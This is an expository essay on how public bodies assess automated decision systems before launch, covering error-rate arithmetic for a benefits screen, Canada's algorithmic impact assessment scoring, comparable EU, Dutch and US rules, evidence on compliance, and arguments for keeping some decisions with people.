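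This study probably understates the researchers' foresight. The incidents come from a database built on media reports, and a journalist is more likely to hear about a faked video than about a tenant who gave up on a delayed application. Harms that build up slowly across a whole society may never be recorded as incidents.

Language models can help people think of more risks. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had a model play the parts of people affected by a system and name others it might affect. The simulated people then exchanged ideas about risks through a network. The tool gave priority to risks raised by those who connected otherwise separate groups, on the theory that they would notice problems specialists overlook.

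To test the tool, Zhou and colleagues divided 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams and asked them to assess a companion chatbot. Some teams started from risks produced by the tool and others from risks that AI practitioners had thought of. Each team then asked what each risk might lead to. Teams with the tool's list named about 21 risks on average, against about 16 for the others. Both groups named about five immediate risks, so the difference was in the indirect ones.

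A longer list of predicted harms is not necessarily better. Nobody checked which of them occurred, and a council might react differently from a group of young chatbot users. Counts also depend on what people treat as a separate risk. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups two incidents together if one specific measure would detect or prevent both, and advice such as "be more careful" does not count as a measure. By that test, a late tax file and an employer who reports wages quarterly are one problem for the council, because checking the date of the wage data would deal with both, while an officer who clears files without reading them is a separate problem.

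Neither study shows a council what proportion of its screen's harms it would find before launch. But they do give it reason to combine people with different knowledge and to use a language model for extra suggestions. A list of possible harms doesn't show how often each will happen, so the council also needs numbers.

### What the screen's error rates mean

Suppose the supplier says that the screen catches 60% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. Of the council's 1,000 monthly applications, 30 are faulty and 970 are correct. The screen therefore gives:

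- 60% of 30, or 18 right flags;
- 10% of 970, or 97 wrong flags.

Only 18 of the 115 flags, about 16%, are right, and the screen misses 12 faulty applications. Wrong flags outnumber right ones because far more applications are correct than faulty. In general, if a share *r* of applications is faulty, and the screen catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of flags that are right is *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*). For half the flags to be right at the council, the screen could wrongly flag at most about 1.9% of correct applications.

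The supplier might prefer to advertise the screen's accuracy, which is 89% because it classifies 891 of the 1,000 applications correctly. A screen that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate but would find no faults.

The screen may still be worth using. It finds 18 faults in the 115 applications it flags, whereas officers checking 115 at random would find only three or four. Compared with the officers' present choices, the screen finds six more faults a month and delays nine more innocent tenants. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the faults are and how a three-week delay affects a household. Without the baseline, a manager might have compared 18 faults found with none and confidently accepted the screen, or compared 97 wrong flags with none and confidently rejected it.

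The base rate, the share of all applications that are faulty, can also differ from one test to the next. With the same error rates, two-thirds of flagged applications would be faulty if the base rate were 25%, but only one-third if it were 8%. Such a difference could produce a gap like the one between the British welfare department's pilot and its live results, even if the algorithm stayed the same.

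An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 190 of the council's correct applications come from tenants with irregular wages and 780 from everyone else. The screen could wrongly flag 57 of the first group and 40 of the second. The total is still 97, but an honest tenant with irregular wages has a 30% chance of a delay, compared with about 5% for any other honest tenant.

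### Past cases, a shadow run and a pilot

The council can check the supplier's figures in three stages, each exposing more people to the screen's mistakes than the last. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* suggests writing down a prediction, with a level of confidence, before seeing each test result. If the council expects 100 wrong flags and gets 200, it has learned that it doesn't understand the screen, even if it would accept 200.

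Testing on past cases harms nobody, and the developers can quickly compare cutoffs and look for groups with high error rates. But the council has reliable answers mainly for applications that officers chose to check, and those may not be typical. The results can also mislead if the share of faulty applications in the test differs from the share in the council's real intake. If the developers test equal numbers of faulty and correct applications, 86% of the flags will be right, compared with 16% when the same screen is used on the real intake. Tan and colleagues also note that new cases often differ from old ones.

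In a shadow run, the screen scores each application as it arrives, but officers do not see the score and decide as before. This reveals problems with live data, such as missing tax records, and shows how many files the screen would send for checking in a busy month. To find out whether the flags are right, the council must again check random samples of flagged and unflagged applications. A shadow run cannot show how the screen affects anyone's behaviour, because nobody acts on it.

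A pilot can begin to show this. The council might use the screen for half of the applications, chosen at random, and keep the old process for the rest. It could then compare delays, withdrawn applications and rent arrears in the two groups. It could also check whether officers accept flags without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. Amsterdam ended its welfare-screening project at the pilot stage. Real tenants can lose money in a pilot, so the council needs a way to pay them quickly when the screen is wrong.

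Even a successful pilot leaves much uncertain. If it covers 1,000 applications, only about 30 will be faulty, so a measured catch rate of 60% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 40% to 75%. Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If no tenant in the pilot loses her home because of the screen, the council can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3 in 1,000. Across all 12,000 applications a year, up to 36 households could still lose their homes because of it. Officers may also take more care during a pilot than they will two years later.

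### When a prediction changes behaviour

Merton's last source is predictions that change what they predict. A benefits screen, for example, can change who applies and what they write. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem a mathematical form. Here θ stands for the screen's settings and D(θ) for the applications that arrive while those settings are in use. A test on past cases uses applications that arrived without the screen, but the council needs to know how the screen will do on D(θ), which does not exist until the council starts using the screen.

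Suppose that applications without a landlord's letter are more likely to be faulty, and the screen gives a missing letter a lot of weight. Advice centres notice and tell everyone to attach one. A year later, nearly all tenants with faulty applications send a letter, so the screen catches fewer of them. Most of the people still without letters are honest tenants whose landlords refuse to write one, so the screen has become less accurate and wrongly flags these tenants.

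The developers can retrain the screen on the new applications, but applicants may then adapt again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on stable settings if applications respond weakly enough to a change in settings. The strength of the response, ε, must be less than γ/β, where γ describes how sharply the measure of error curves and β describes how quickly its slope can change. With a stronger response, retraining may never settle. Even if it does, the final settings are only the best fit to the applications that the screen itself has brought about, and different settings might have served everyone better.

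The screen can also distort its own training data without any change in applicants' behaviour. Suppose 3% of applications are faulty in each of two districts. Over a year, the screen sends 960 applications from the first district for checking and 240 from the second, and within each district it chooses no better than chance. Officers will find about 29 faults in the first and 7 in the second. If a developer trains the next version on the number of faults found, it will rate the first district as four times as risky. Dividing the faults by the checks would reveal the mistake, and so would checking a small random sample from both districts every month.

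Targets can affect officials in much the same way. The economist Charles Goodhart and the social scientist Donald Campbell observed in the 1970s that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to control or reward conduct. If the council judges the screen by faults found, officers may begin to record a missing signature as a fault. If it judges the office by speed, they may refuse incomplete applications instead of telephoning the tenant. In both cases the figures would improve, but tenants would be no better off. The council can make this harder by also tracking a measure that such behavior would worsen, such as the number of successful appeals, and by having someone outside the benefits department recheck a few files.

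### Collingridge's dilemma

Behaviour can take years to change, so the changes are hard to assess before launch. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that any new technology is easy to change at first, but people cannot yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are visible, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. If he is right, the council will assess the screen when it knows least about its effects, and by the time it knows more, it may have dismissed the officers who could do the work without it.

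Defenders of assessment reply that a council can go beyond a prediction on paper without launching the screen in full. It can use the screen for 5% of applications, then 25%, then all of them, and learn from each stage while the old process is still running. Some design faults are also visible very early. Leveson and Thomas argue that hazard analysis can start when a system is only a concept, before mistakes become costly to correct.

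This reply works only if the council is willing to stop. It should therefore write down its conditions for stopping before the pilot, when no manager has yet staked a reputation on the results. It might decide to halt if the screen wrongly flags any large group of tenants at more than twice the average rate. The screen that delayed 30% of honest tenants with irregular wages would be halted under that condition, even though its average of 10% was what the supplier had promised.

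To be able to stop, the council must also keep enough trained officers to go back to the old process, so it cannot collect all of the savings that made the screen attractive. How much of those savings it should give up to learn more depends on how hard the harms would be to undo. Staged introduction also fails to reveal effects that appear only at full scale. A landlord may ignore one late payment during a small pilot, but if many of his tenants pay late after the full launch, he may stop letting to benefit claimants.

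## Official impact assessments and what they change

The council with the housing benefit screen tests it thoroughly because it wants to know the results. A sponsor that doesn't want to know them could skip the tests, so several governments have written rules for impact assessments. An impact assessment is a structured study, done before launch, of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what would reduce the harm. In Canada, departments answer a questionnaire, and their answers determine the system's impact level, a risk grade from I to IV. The level determines which safeguards the system must have.

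### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. It covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions, roughly those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. About 97 institutions fall under it, according to the Government of Canada. The Canada Revenue Agency does not, because of the statute that governs it, and the directive also excludes national security systems. A department need not assess a program that only applies a plain legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, or one that it bought before April 2020 and has not significantly changed. It must finish any required assessment before a pilot begins, because a pilot affects real people and so counts as real use.

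The senior official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for completing the questionnaire. In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions measure risk and can add up to 169 points:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
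| System, including who built it and who answers for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, meaning what the department is doing about the risks, and are worth up to 77 points. Consultations account for 10 of those points, and the other 67 come from measures such as data checks, audit trails, privacy protections and a way to appeal.

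The Government of Canada publishes the tool's code and explains there that each answer's label ends in its weight, so anyone can look up how many points each answer adds. In its example, "yes" adds three points and "no" adds none. Comparing scores between years is harder because the questions change. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions worth at most 126 points in total, so a raw score of 98 would have been 78% of the maximum then and is 58% now.

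If the mitigation points are below 61.6, which is 80% of the maximum, the final score equals the risk points. If they are 61.6 or more, the final score is 85% of the risk points. Dividing the final score by 169 gives a percentage. Level I covers 0% to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75% and Level IV 76% to 100%. These ranges leave small gaps, which the tool presumably closes by rounding. For example, a score of 85 is 50.3%, which falls between Levels II and III.

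### What a single mitigation point can change

Suppose a Canadian department wants to use the council's screen, and its answers about risk add up to 98. That is 58% of 169, which puts the screen at Level III. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 83.3, or 49%, and the screen moves to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the score gets no deduction and the screen stays at Level III.

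The difference matters because of the safeguards attached to each level. The directive's April 2023 text set them as follows:

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
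| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, after a refusal | Individual, after a refusal | Individual, after a refusal |
| Study of effects by gender and other characteristics | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
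| Plan for when the system is unavailable | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Other duties apply at every level. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), departments must test the data and the model for accuracy and bias before production, and check that the data are relevant and up to date. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but under the current tool the type of review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

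Once the department earns its 62nd mitigation point, it no longer needs an officer to make the final decision or its most senior official to approve the launch, so it could let the screen hold payments by itself. The deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards early, and a system with good data checks and a working appeal process is probably less dangerous than one without them. But the points may come from measures that do nothing to replace an officer's judgment on an unusual file. A privacy assessment, for example, protects a tenant's bank details but does not help her if the screen misreads her wages.

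A department also gets either the full 15% or nothing. One with 77 mitigation points gets no more than one with 62, so the scoring gives it no incentive to go past 62. It can reach 62 without consulting anyone, including tenants, because the measures outside the consultation section are worth 67 points.

The deduction can move a system with a raw score between about 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II. A Level IV system with fewer than about 150 of the 169 risk points falls to Level III after the deduction and no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

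A different problem is that the areas are added together, so harmless answers about data and software can offset a severe effect on people. A system that makes irreversible decisions about people's health could get the maximum 60 points for impact and type of decision. If it scored nothing in the other areas, its total would be 36%, or Level II, although the directive describes Level IV as the level for irreversible effects. This case is extreme, because real systems of this kind would also get points for personal data and for the groups they serve. A rule that assigned any irreversible harm to Level III or IV would prevent this offsetting.

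### Unknown answers and outside reviewers

When officials don't know the answer to a question in the questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department that doesn't know whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. But for the risk questions, not knowing an answer makes the system look safer.

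Suppose the screen has 98 risk points and no deduction, and 14 of those points come from questions about the data that someone had to investigate, such as where the wage records came from and whether anyone had checked them for bias. A department that had not investigated would choose the lowest-scoring options and could end up with 84 points, which is 49.7%, or Level II. It would reach the lower level by knowing less about its data, the area that carries the most points. Reversing the instruction for the risk questions would be a simple fix, since officials would then have a reason to investigate.

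Outside reviewers can catch some of these gaps. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to begin by checking the department's answers against the evidence. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should discuss it with the department and wait until it has been dealt with before continuing. Reviewers should have at least five years' work experience, or a combination of education and experience that the department accepts. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review, and advises departments to choose outside reviewers and to be wary of two departments reviewing each other's systems.

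However, the department chooses the reviewer and may pay them. It can publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review, and reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. A critical review may embarrass a department into making changes, but the reviewer has no power to stop the launch. Level I has no reviewer, so a department whose unknown answers kept its score below 43 points would also avoid the person best placed to question those answers.

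Officials can also try out different answers. According to its start page, an older version of the Government of Canada's questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, keeps answers on the user's own computer, takes at least 35 minutes, and can be used as often as needed. Trying several designs is sensible, because a team may discover that dropping one source of personal data lowers the risk. But a team can also look for wording that brings the score under 51%, and nobody outside would see the earlier attempts.

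The Secretariat wants departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before production. A reader could learn a good deal about what the assessment changed by comparing the two versions, but departments are only required to publish the final results.

### Who can stop a system under other rules

The European Union, the Netherlands, the Council of Europe and the United States have their own rules or methods, none of which produces a score like Canada's. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain users of high-risk AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Dutch government offers its public bodies the IAMA (FRAIA in English), a guided discussion of an algorithm's effects on human rights. NTA 8047, published in July 2026, is a Dutch technical agreement on testing profiling. HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing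 risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the United States, the White House budget office set the rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 (2025).

| Rule or method | What must happen before launch | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A published questionnaire and, from Level II, an outside review | The department; at Level IV also the Treasury Board, by withholding approval |
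| AI Act, Article 27 | A written assessment, whose results go to the market surveillance authority | The public body; the authority can intervene, but the launch does not wait for its consent |
| IAMA | A discussion of purpose, data, algorithm, use and affected rights, where the organisation adopts it | The organisation using the algorithm |
| NTA 8047 | Tests of profiling, where the organisation adopts the standard | Nobody, unless a law or contract supplies the power |
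| HUDERIA | Risk analysis, consultation, impact assessment and a mitigation plan, where a country adopts the method | Whomever that country chooses |
| M-25-21 | Testing and an impact assessment for high-impact uses, unless waived | The agency, which must stop a use that fails the requirements |

Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private firms that provide public services. A European council that wanted to use the housing screen would have to describe how it would use the screen, how often and for how long. It would also have to identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harm they might suffer, say who would oversee the screen, and explain what it would do if the harm occurred, including how tenants could complain. For a similar system later, the council could reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one from the supplier. This saves work, but a supplier in another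 country is unlikely to know how many of the council's tenants get their wages in cash.

The authority that receives the results can investigate a system that appears to endanger people's rights and order changes or a withdrawal, but it does not grade the results or license the screen. A council that reports a serious risk may therefore attract more attention than one that submits a bland assessment. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk uses of this kind to December 2027. Until then a council can launch a benefits screen without an Article 27 assessment, though data protection law may already require a separate study of privacy risks.

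The Act also covers less software than Canada's directive. It does not apply to programs that only follow rules written by people, whereas a Canadian department has to assess such a program if it assists or replaces an official's judgment. Many harmful benefits systems only followed such rules, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed debts from people by averaging their income. Canada's directive might not cover a scheme like that either, because it excludes programs that merely automate a calculation, and it would be hard to settle whether averaging a year's income to estimate what someone earned in March is a calculation or a judgment.

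The IAMA relies more on discussion than on forms. Managers, lawyers, data specialists and others discuss the algorithm's purpose, data and workings, and how staff will use it, then consider which rights it may restrict and whether the restriction is justified. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reported on a series of pilots, which led to calls for municipalities that use the same algorithm to share their work, and for a clearer account of how the IAMA relates to the many other assessments. The report also recommended exploring whether to align the IAMA with Article 27. A revised version followed in February 2026. Such a discussion may uncover problems that the questions in a points system don't cover, but its value depends on who takes part and on whether the manager who wants the system listens.

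A standard such as NTA 8047 adds an agreed way to test, which both the questionnaire and the discussion lack. A department can claim in good faith that it has "tested for bias" after comparing two error rates on a small sample. With a standard, an auditor or a court can ask whether the department ran the tests that others in the field consider necessary. The standard still leaves open how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

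HUDERIA starts with an analysis of the setting, which determines how much further assessment a system needs. The assessors then consult the people the system may affect, judge possible harms by their scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood, and write a plan to reduce them. Unlike the Canadian score, this method lets one irreversible harm dominate the outcome. The assessors repeat parts of the process as the system changes. But the method is not legally binding, and two countries could both adopt it and still give the final decision to very different people.

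M-25-21 requires an agency to describe the risks of a high-impact system and, unlike the European article, to test the system before using it. A use is "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical work, but the agency must report each waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. The agency can also exempt a limited pilot under certain conditions. In Canada, an official who wants an exception must ask a government-wide review board, which probably makes exceptions harder to get.

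### Whether public bodies follow the rules

By August 2024, five years after the directive took effect, Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reported that nearly half concerned the immigration department. In November 2025 the government published a list of AI uses. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) counted more than 400 systems at 42 institutions.

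Departments' real rate of compliance with the directive could be far higher than the 5% found by dividing 22 by 400, but nobody can calculate it from these figures. The list of 400 includes research projects and tools that play no part in decisions about people, as well as systems too old to be covered, and its date is more than a year later. It also leaves out some of the rule-based programs that the directive does cover. The OECD describes the register as an early version that officials assembled from existing sources, including the published assessments, requests under the access to information law and answers to parliamentary questions. Their reliance on these sources suggests that the government had no reliable central records of its systems.

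The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat evidently had doubts too. Its *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* lists "increase and verify departmental compliance" among the review's goals and proposes that departments report whether they comply. The draft wording in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have departments submit a summary before production and record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where officials overrode the system. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had already listed peer review, periodic updates and the timing of publication among the difficulties.

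The June 2025 amendments were meant to make senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems, so it is too early to tell whether the changes worked. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can take whatever measure it considers appropriate under Canada's financial administration law, and it can choose to do very little.

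Published assessments also vary in quality. Benoit Deshaies, who helped oversee the process at the Secretariat, told Kaye they had improved over five years. He thought the early ones were worse because IT departments wrote many of them without knowing enough about law or human rights. He suggested that departments do better when they work with his team, but they aren't required to.

An uneven record can still help the people a system affects. The Canadian immigration lawyer Will Tao had criticised the process, and he and others had asked for the underlying studies of gender and other characteristics, with little success. Then the immigration department published one for a tool that sorts work permit applications from young people. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. A lawyer who knows this can check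 whether the tool put a client in the wrong group. However, this information came from a supporting study, and lawyers would have learned much less from the score itself.

Disclosure is patchy in Australia as well. The Australian Information Commissioner reviewed 23 public bodies and found that only four clearly disclosed their use of automated decisions. This is weak evidence of how carefully the other 19 had prepared their systems, but a person who doesn't know that software decided her claim can hardly contest its logic. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, open to independent scrutiny, and the government has consulted on one. *Automated Decision Making* (Gregor, Wong and colleagues, 2025) still described the law as evolving.

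American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and Caputo reports that they class about 12% of these uses as high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the required practices to high-impact uses or obtain a waiver. The number of waivers alone would be a poor measure of compliance. An agency with no waivers may have met every requirement, or it may have decided that an awkward system was not high-impact, so the required practices never applied and it needed no waiver. To tell which, an outsider would have to examine the uses that the agency classed as ordinary.

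New York City's law on automated hiring tools has the same weakness, since it leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. Employers do not govern anyone, but the law is a useful test of this approach because researchers have measured its results. Since July 2023, employers who use software to substantially assist or replace a hiring decision have needed an independent bias audit from the past year, a public summary of its results and a notice to applicants. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

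The title refers to how hard that result is to interpret. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its managers rely on the score too little for the law to apply. The city relied heavily on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about software they have never heard of. In December 2025, an audit of the city's enforcement by New York State's comptroller found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where city officials had found one problem. Such rules need an inspector who will check the organisations that publish nothing.

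### Whether an assessment changes the decision

A department can comply fully with the assessment rules and still launch the system it first planned. Showing that an assessment made a difference would require comparing the plan before it with the system afterwards. Canada's published results don't allow this comparison. They also leave out any project that officials abandoned after a bad first score, because a system that never reaches production needs no final assessment. The lack of known cancellations is therefore weak evidence that assessments never stop projects. Amsterdam stopped its welfare-screening project, but only after a live pilot.

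Governments have more experience with regulatory and environmental impact assessments than with algorithmic ones. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, found that officials often did the minimum and that assessments often fell short of their aims. In the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK, regulatory assessments tended to start after a policy had taken shape. The Dutch template left little room to consider alternatives. An algorithmic assessment that begins after a department has signed with a supplier would also leave little room for them.

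Some evidence suggests that filling in an assessment can change how people think. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) gave 38 university students roles such as scientist or product manager and had teams complete one of three real assessments, including Canada's, for an imagined generative AI system. Some students changed their view of the system's risks and of how much responsibility experts have for preventing harm. They also doubted that the forms would help people foresee or reduce much of that harm. Unlike the students, an official has a budget and launch date to protect, and might learn the same thing without acting on it.

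The legal scholar Andrew Selbst made a similar argument in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Regulators know less about a system than the organisation building it, so they let the organisation decide which harms to study and what response is reasonable. But the organisation also wants to launch on time and avoid liability, and its compliance staff turn an open question about harm into a procedure that fits those aims. If regulators accept the procedure as proof of good conduct, the assessment protects the organisation more than the people affected. Selbst wrote mainly about companies, but a government department that has promised savings to its minister has similar reasons to prefer an answer that lets it go ahead, and in Canada it can choose both the answers and the reviewer.

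Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, add that assessors construct "impacts" by turning what happens to people into categories that an organisation can measure and manage, and that these categories may bear little resemblance to the harm. Assessors could fairly record a three-week delay in housing benefit as "moderate economic impact, likely reversible", but a tenant whose landlord evicted her in the second week would not recognise her experience in that description. On this account, more honest officials would not solve the whole problem, because the questions they answer would still leave out much of what matters to the tenant.

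Defenders can accept most of this. Selbst wants to keep assessments because their records can help governments learn about these systems and write better rules later. Tao's use of the immigration study supports him. A department that assesses its system for selfish reasons still leaves a document that others can check, and without a duty to assess, there might be no document. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* calls assessments a useful tool for making accountability part of normal practice, but lists conditions to consider before using them more widely. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) likewise says their effectiveness depends on an institution's incentives and how it carries out the assessments.

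The evidence so far supports the defenders' claims about disclosure better than their claims about prevention. Young and Kneese worked on a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2025), they consider how an organisation responds to the evidence to be the most important question. A sponsor who controls that response can accept the assessment and proceed without acting on its findings.

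The institute's work with Britain's National Health Service suggests a way round this. It designed an assessment for developers who wanted access to a national collection of medical images. Developers would examine the possible harms, discuss them with patients and members of the public, and submit the result to a committee that decided who got the data. The committee controlled data the developers needed and had no part in building the product. Canada comes closest to this at Level IV, where a system needs the Treasury Board's approval. A benefits screen that scores 49% needs no approval from outside the department that wants to use it.

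## The case for keeping some decisions with people

Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, because mistakes at those levels do more damage. People who take the third position would go further and keep some decisions with officials even if tests showed that a machine made fewer mistakes. They rely on three arguments: that a government owes people reasons for its decisions from someone who is accountable for them, that some choices can't be settled by calculation, and that a prediction of what someone will do is a poor basis for deciding how to treat them. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and each would keep a different set of decisions with people.

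### Reasons from someone who answers for them

Suppose the council lets its screen refuse claims, and the screen makes fewer mistakes than the officers did. A tenant asks why it refused hers. If the only answer is that claims like hers usually turn out to be faulty, she can't tell whether the council applied the rules correctly, and she has nobody's reasoning to dispute. The philosopher John Danaher generalises this worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He argues that a public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. When officials rely on systems that nobody can follow, people can do neither, even if the results improve. Danaher considers resisting such systems and adapting to them, and doubts that either would fully work.

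Danielle Citron, a law professor, made a narrower claim in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Under American law, people who are losing a public benefit generally have a right to notice and a chance to be heard, but automated systems often sent notices that gave no usable reasons. Programmers also changed the law by accident. Citron reported that programmers in Colorado had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, and the public had no chance to comment on them. She wanted systems to record which rules they applied in each case, and hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on the computer. She also wanted agencies to avoid automating decisions that call for discretion, but her remedies would still allow a great deal of automation.

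Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures give agencies power because agency staff have expertise and can respond to circumstances. An agency that buys a system its staff cannot explain has therefore given up part of the justification for its power.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) entirely separates legitimacy from performance, defining legitimacy as a widespread belief among the governed that those in power use it rightfully. He notes that social media companies gave far more people the means to publish, yet the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules for speech. In his view, AI rules need to come from an institution that people already recognise, in a form they can follow, with a credible review for anyone who objects. He thinks a published account of what the system does, a short letter of reasons after a serious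 decision and a proper review could be enough, without an explanation of every output.

A definition based on belief is weak because a well-written letter might persuade tenants to accept a screening system that treats them badly. Danaher's standard avoids this problem by requiring that people can in fact understand and take part. But officials often fail that standard too. An officer's refusal letter may contain only stock paragraphs. In Miami, asylum applicants' chances depended on which judge they got, and they could hardly have learned this from the judge's reasons.

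This reply refutes the claim that only people give honest reasons, but the decision still needs someone to answer for it, someone a tribunal can question and an employer can discipline. A council could meet that need by naming an official responsible for the screen, publishing the screen's rules and having people hear appeals. The legitimacy argument therefore strongly supports keeping rule-making and appeals with people, but only weakly supports having an officer make every initial decision.

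### Choices that are not calculations

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. Another computer scientist, John McCarthy, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum answered that a computer might reach correct verdicts, but on grounds no human being should accept, because understanding loss or shame comes from living a human life. McCarthy wrote in a review of the book that using a computer therapist would be moral if it cured people.

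They disagreed about whether the reasons for a decision matter apart from its result, and no experiment can settle that. Weizenbaum's readers could assume that a computer could not respond sensibly to a tenant who missed an interview because her father was dying. A language model can now write a sympathetic paragraph about her, so his argument has to rest on the view that mercy means little from something that has never lost anyone. Many people share this view, but others would care only whether the tenant kept her home.

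A more practical version of the argument rests on the kind of decision being made, not on what machines can feel. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, contrast a benefit for everyone listed as a citizen in a database with one for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. UTS (2026), the Australian university where they work, calls automating the second kind of decision more dangerous because such decisions have no single right answer. A supplier therefore can't use an error rate to show that its program decides better than people.

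The officers have no such evidence either, and their discretion leaves room for prejudice as well as mercy. If neither side can show that it judges better, the dispute is again about legitimacy, or who has the authority to decide. Weizenbaum's argument adds most when the decision is an act of mercy or condemnation, such as sentencing, and least when an officer fills in the details of a vague rule in much the same way every time.

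### Predicting what a person will do

The remaining argument is about whether predictive optimization works. This method uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) found 47 examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child welfare score. The same problems kept recurring, seven in all, and better technology could remove only some of them. The table applies the seven problems to a council that scores tenants on their risk of falling behind with the rent and assigns caseworkers to those with the highest scores.

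| Problem | At the council | What better technology could do |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The score shows who may fall behind, but not whom a caseworker would help | Little, unless the council also runs trials of the help itself |
| The data measure something other than the aim | A tenant who skips meals to pay her rent looks safe | Better records would narrow the gap, but a better algorithm would not |
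| New cases differ from the training data | The model learned from a city with lower rents | Much, through local data and retraining, though some tenants will already have lost out |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Next year's arrears depend on illnesses and redundancies that have not happened | Something, up to a limit that nobody knows |
| Error rates differ between groups | The score is less reliable for tenants with irregular wages | Something, but reducing one gap can widen another if the groups' true rates differ |
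| People cannot contest the decision | A tenant can prove what she earned, but not what she will do | Show her which facts counted, but not prove the forecast wrong |
| People adapt to the measure | Tenants borrow from lenders to keep their rent records clean | Make the score harder to manipulate for a while |

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers who claim such a system is legitimate because it is accurate should first have to show how they have dealt with these problems.

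There is good evidence that some life outcomes are hard to predict. Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams detailed records of more than 4,000 American families, collected over many years, and asked them to predict six later outcomes, including eviction. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula using four facts about each family. Newer models may get more out of such records, but the records can't include later events, such as a parent losing a job, that could affect the outcome.

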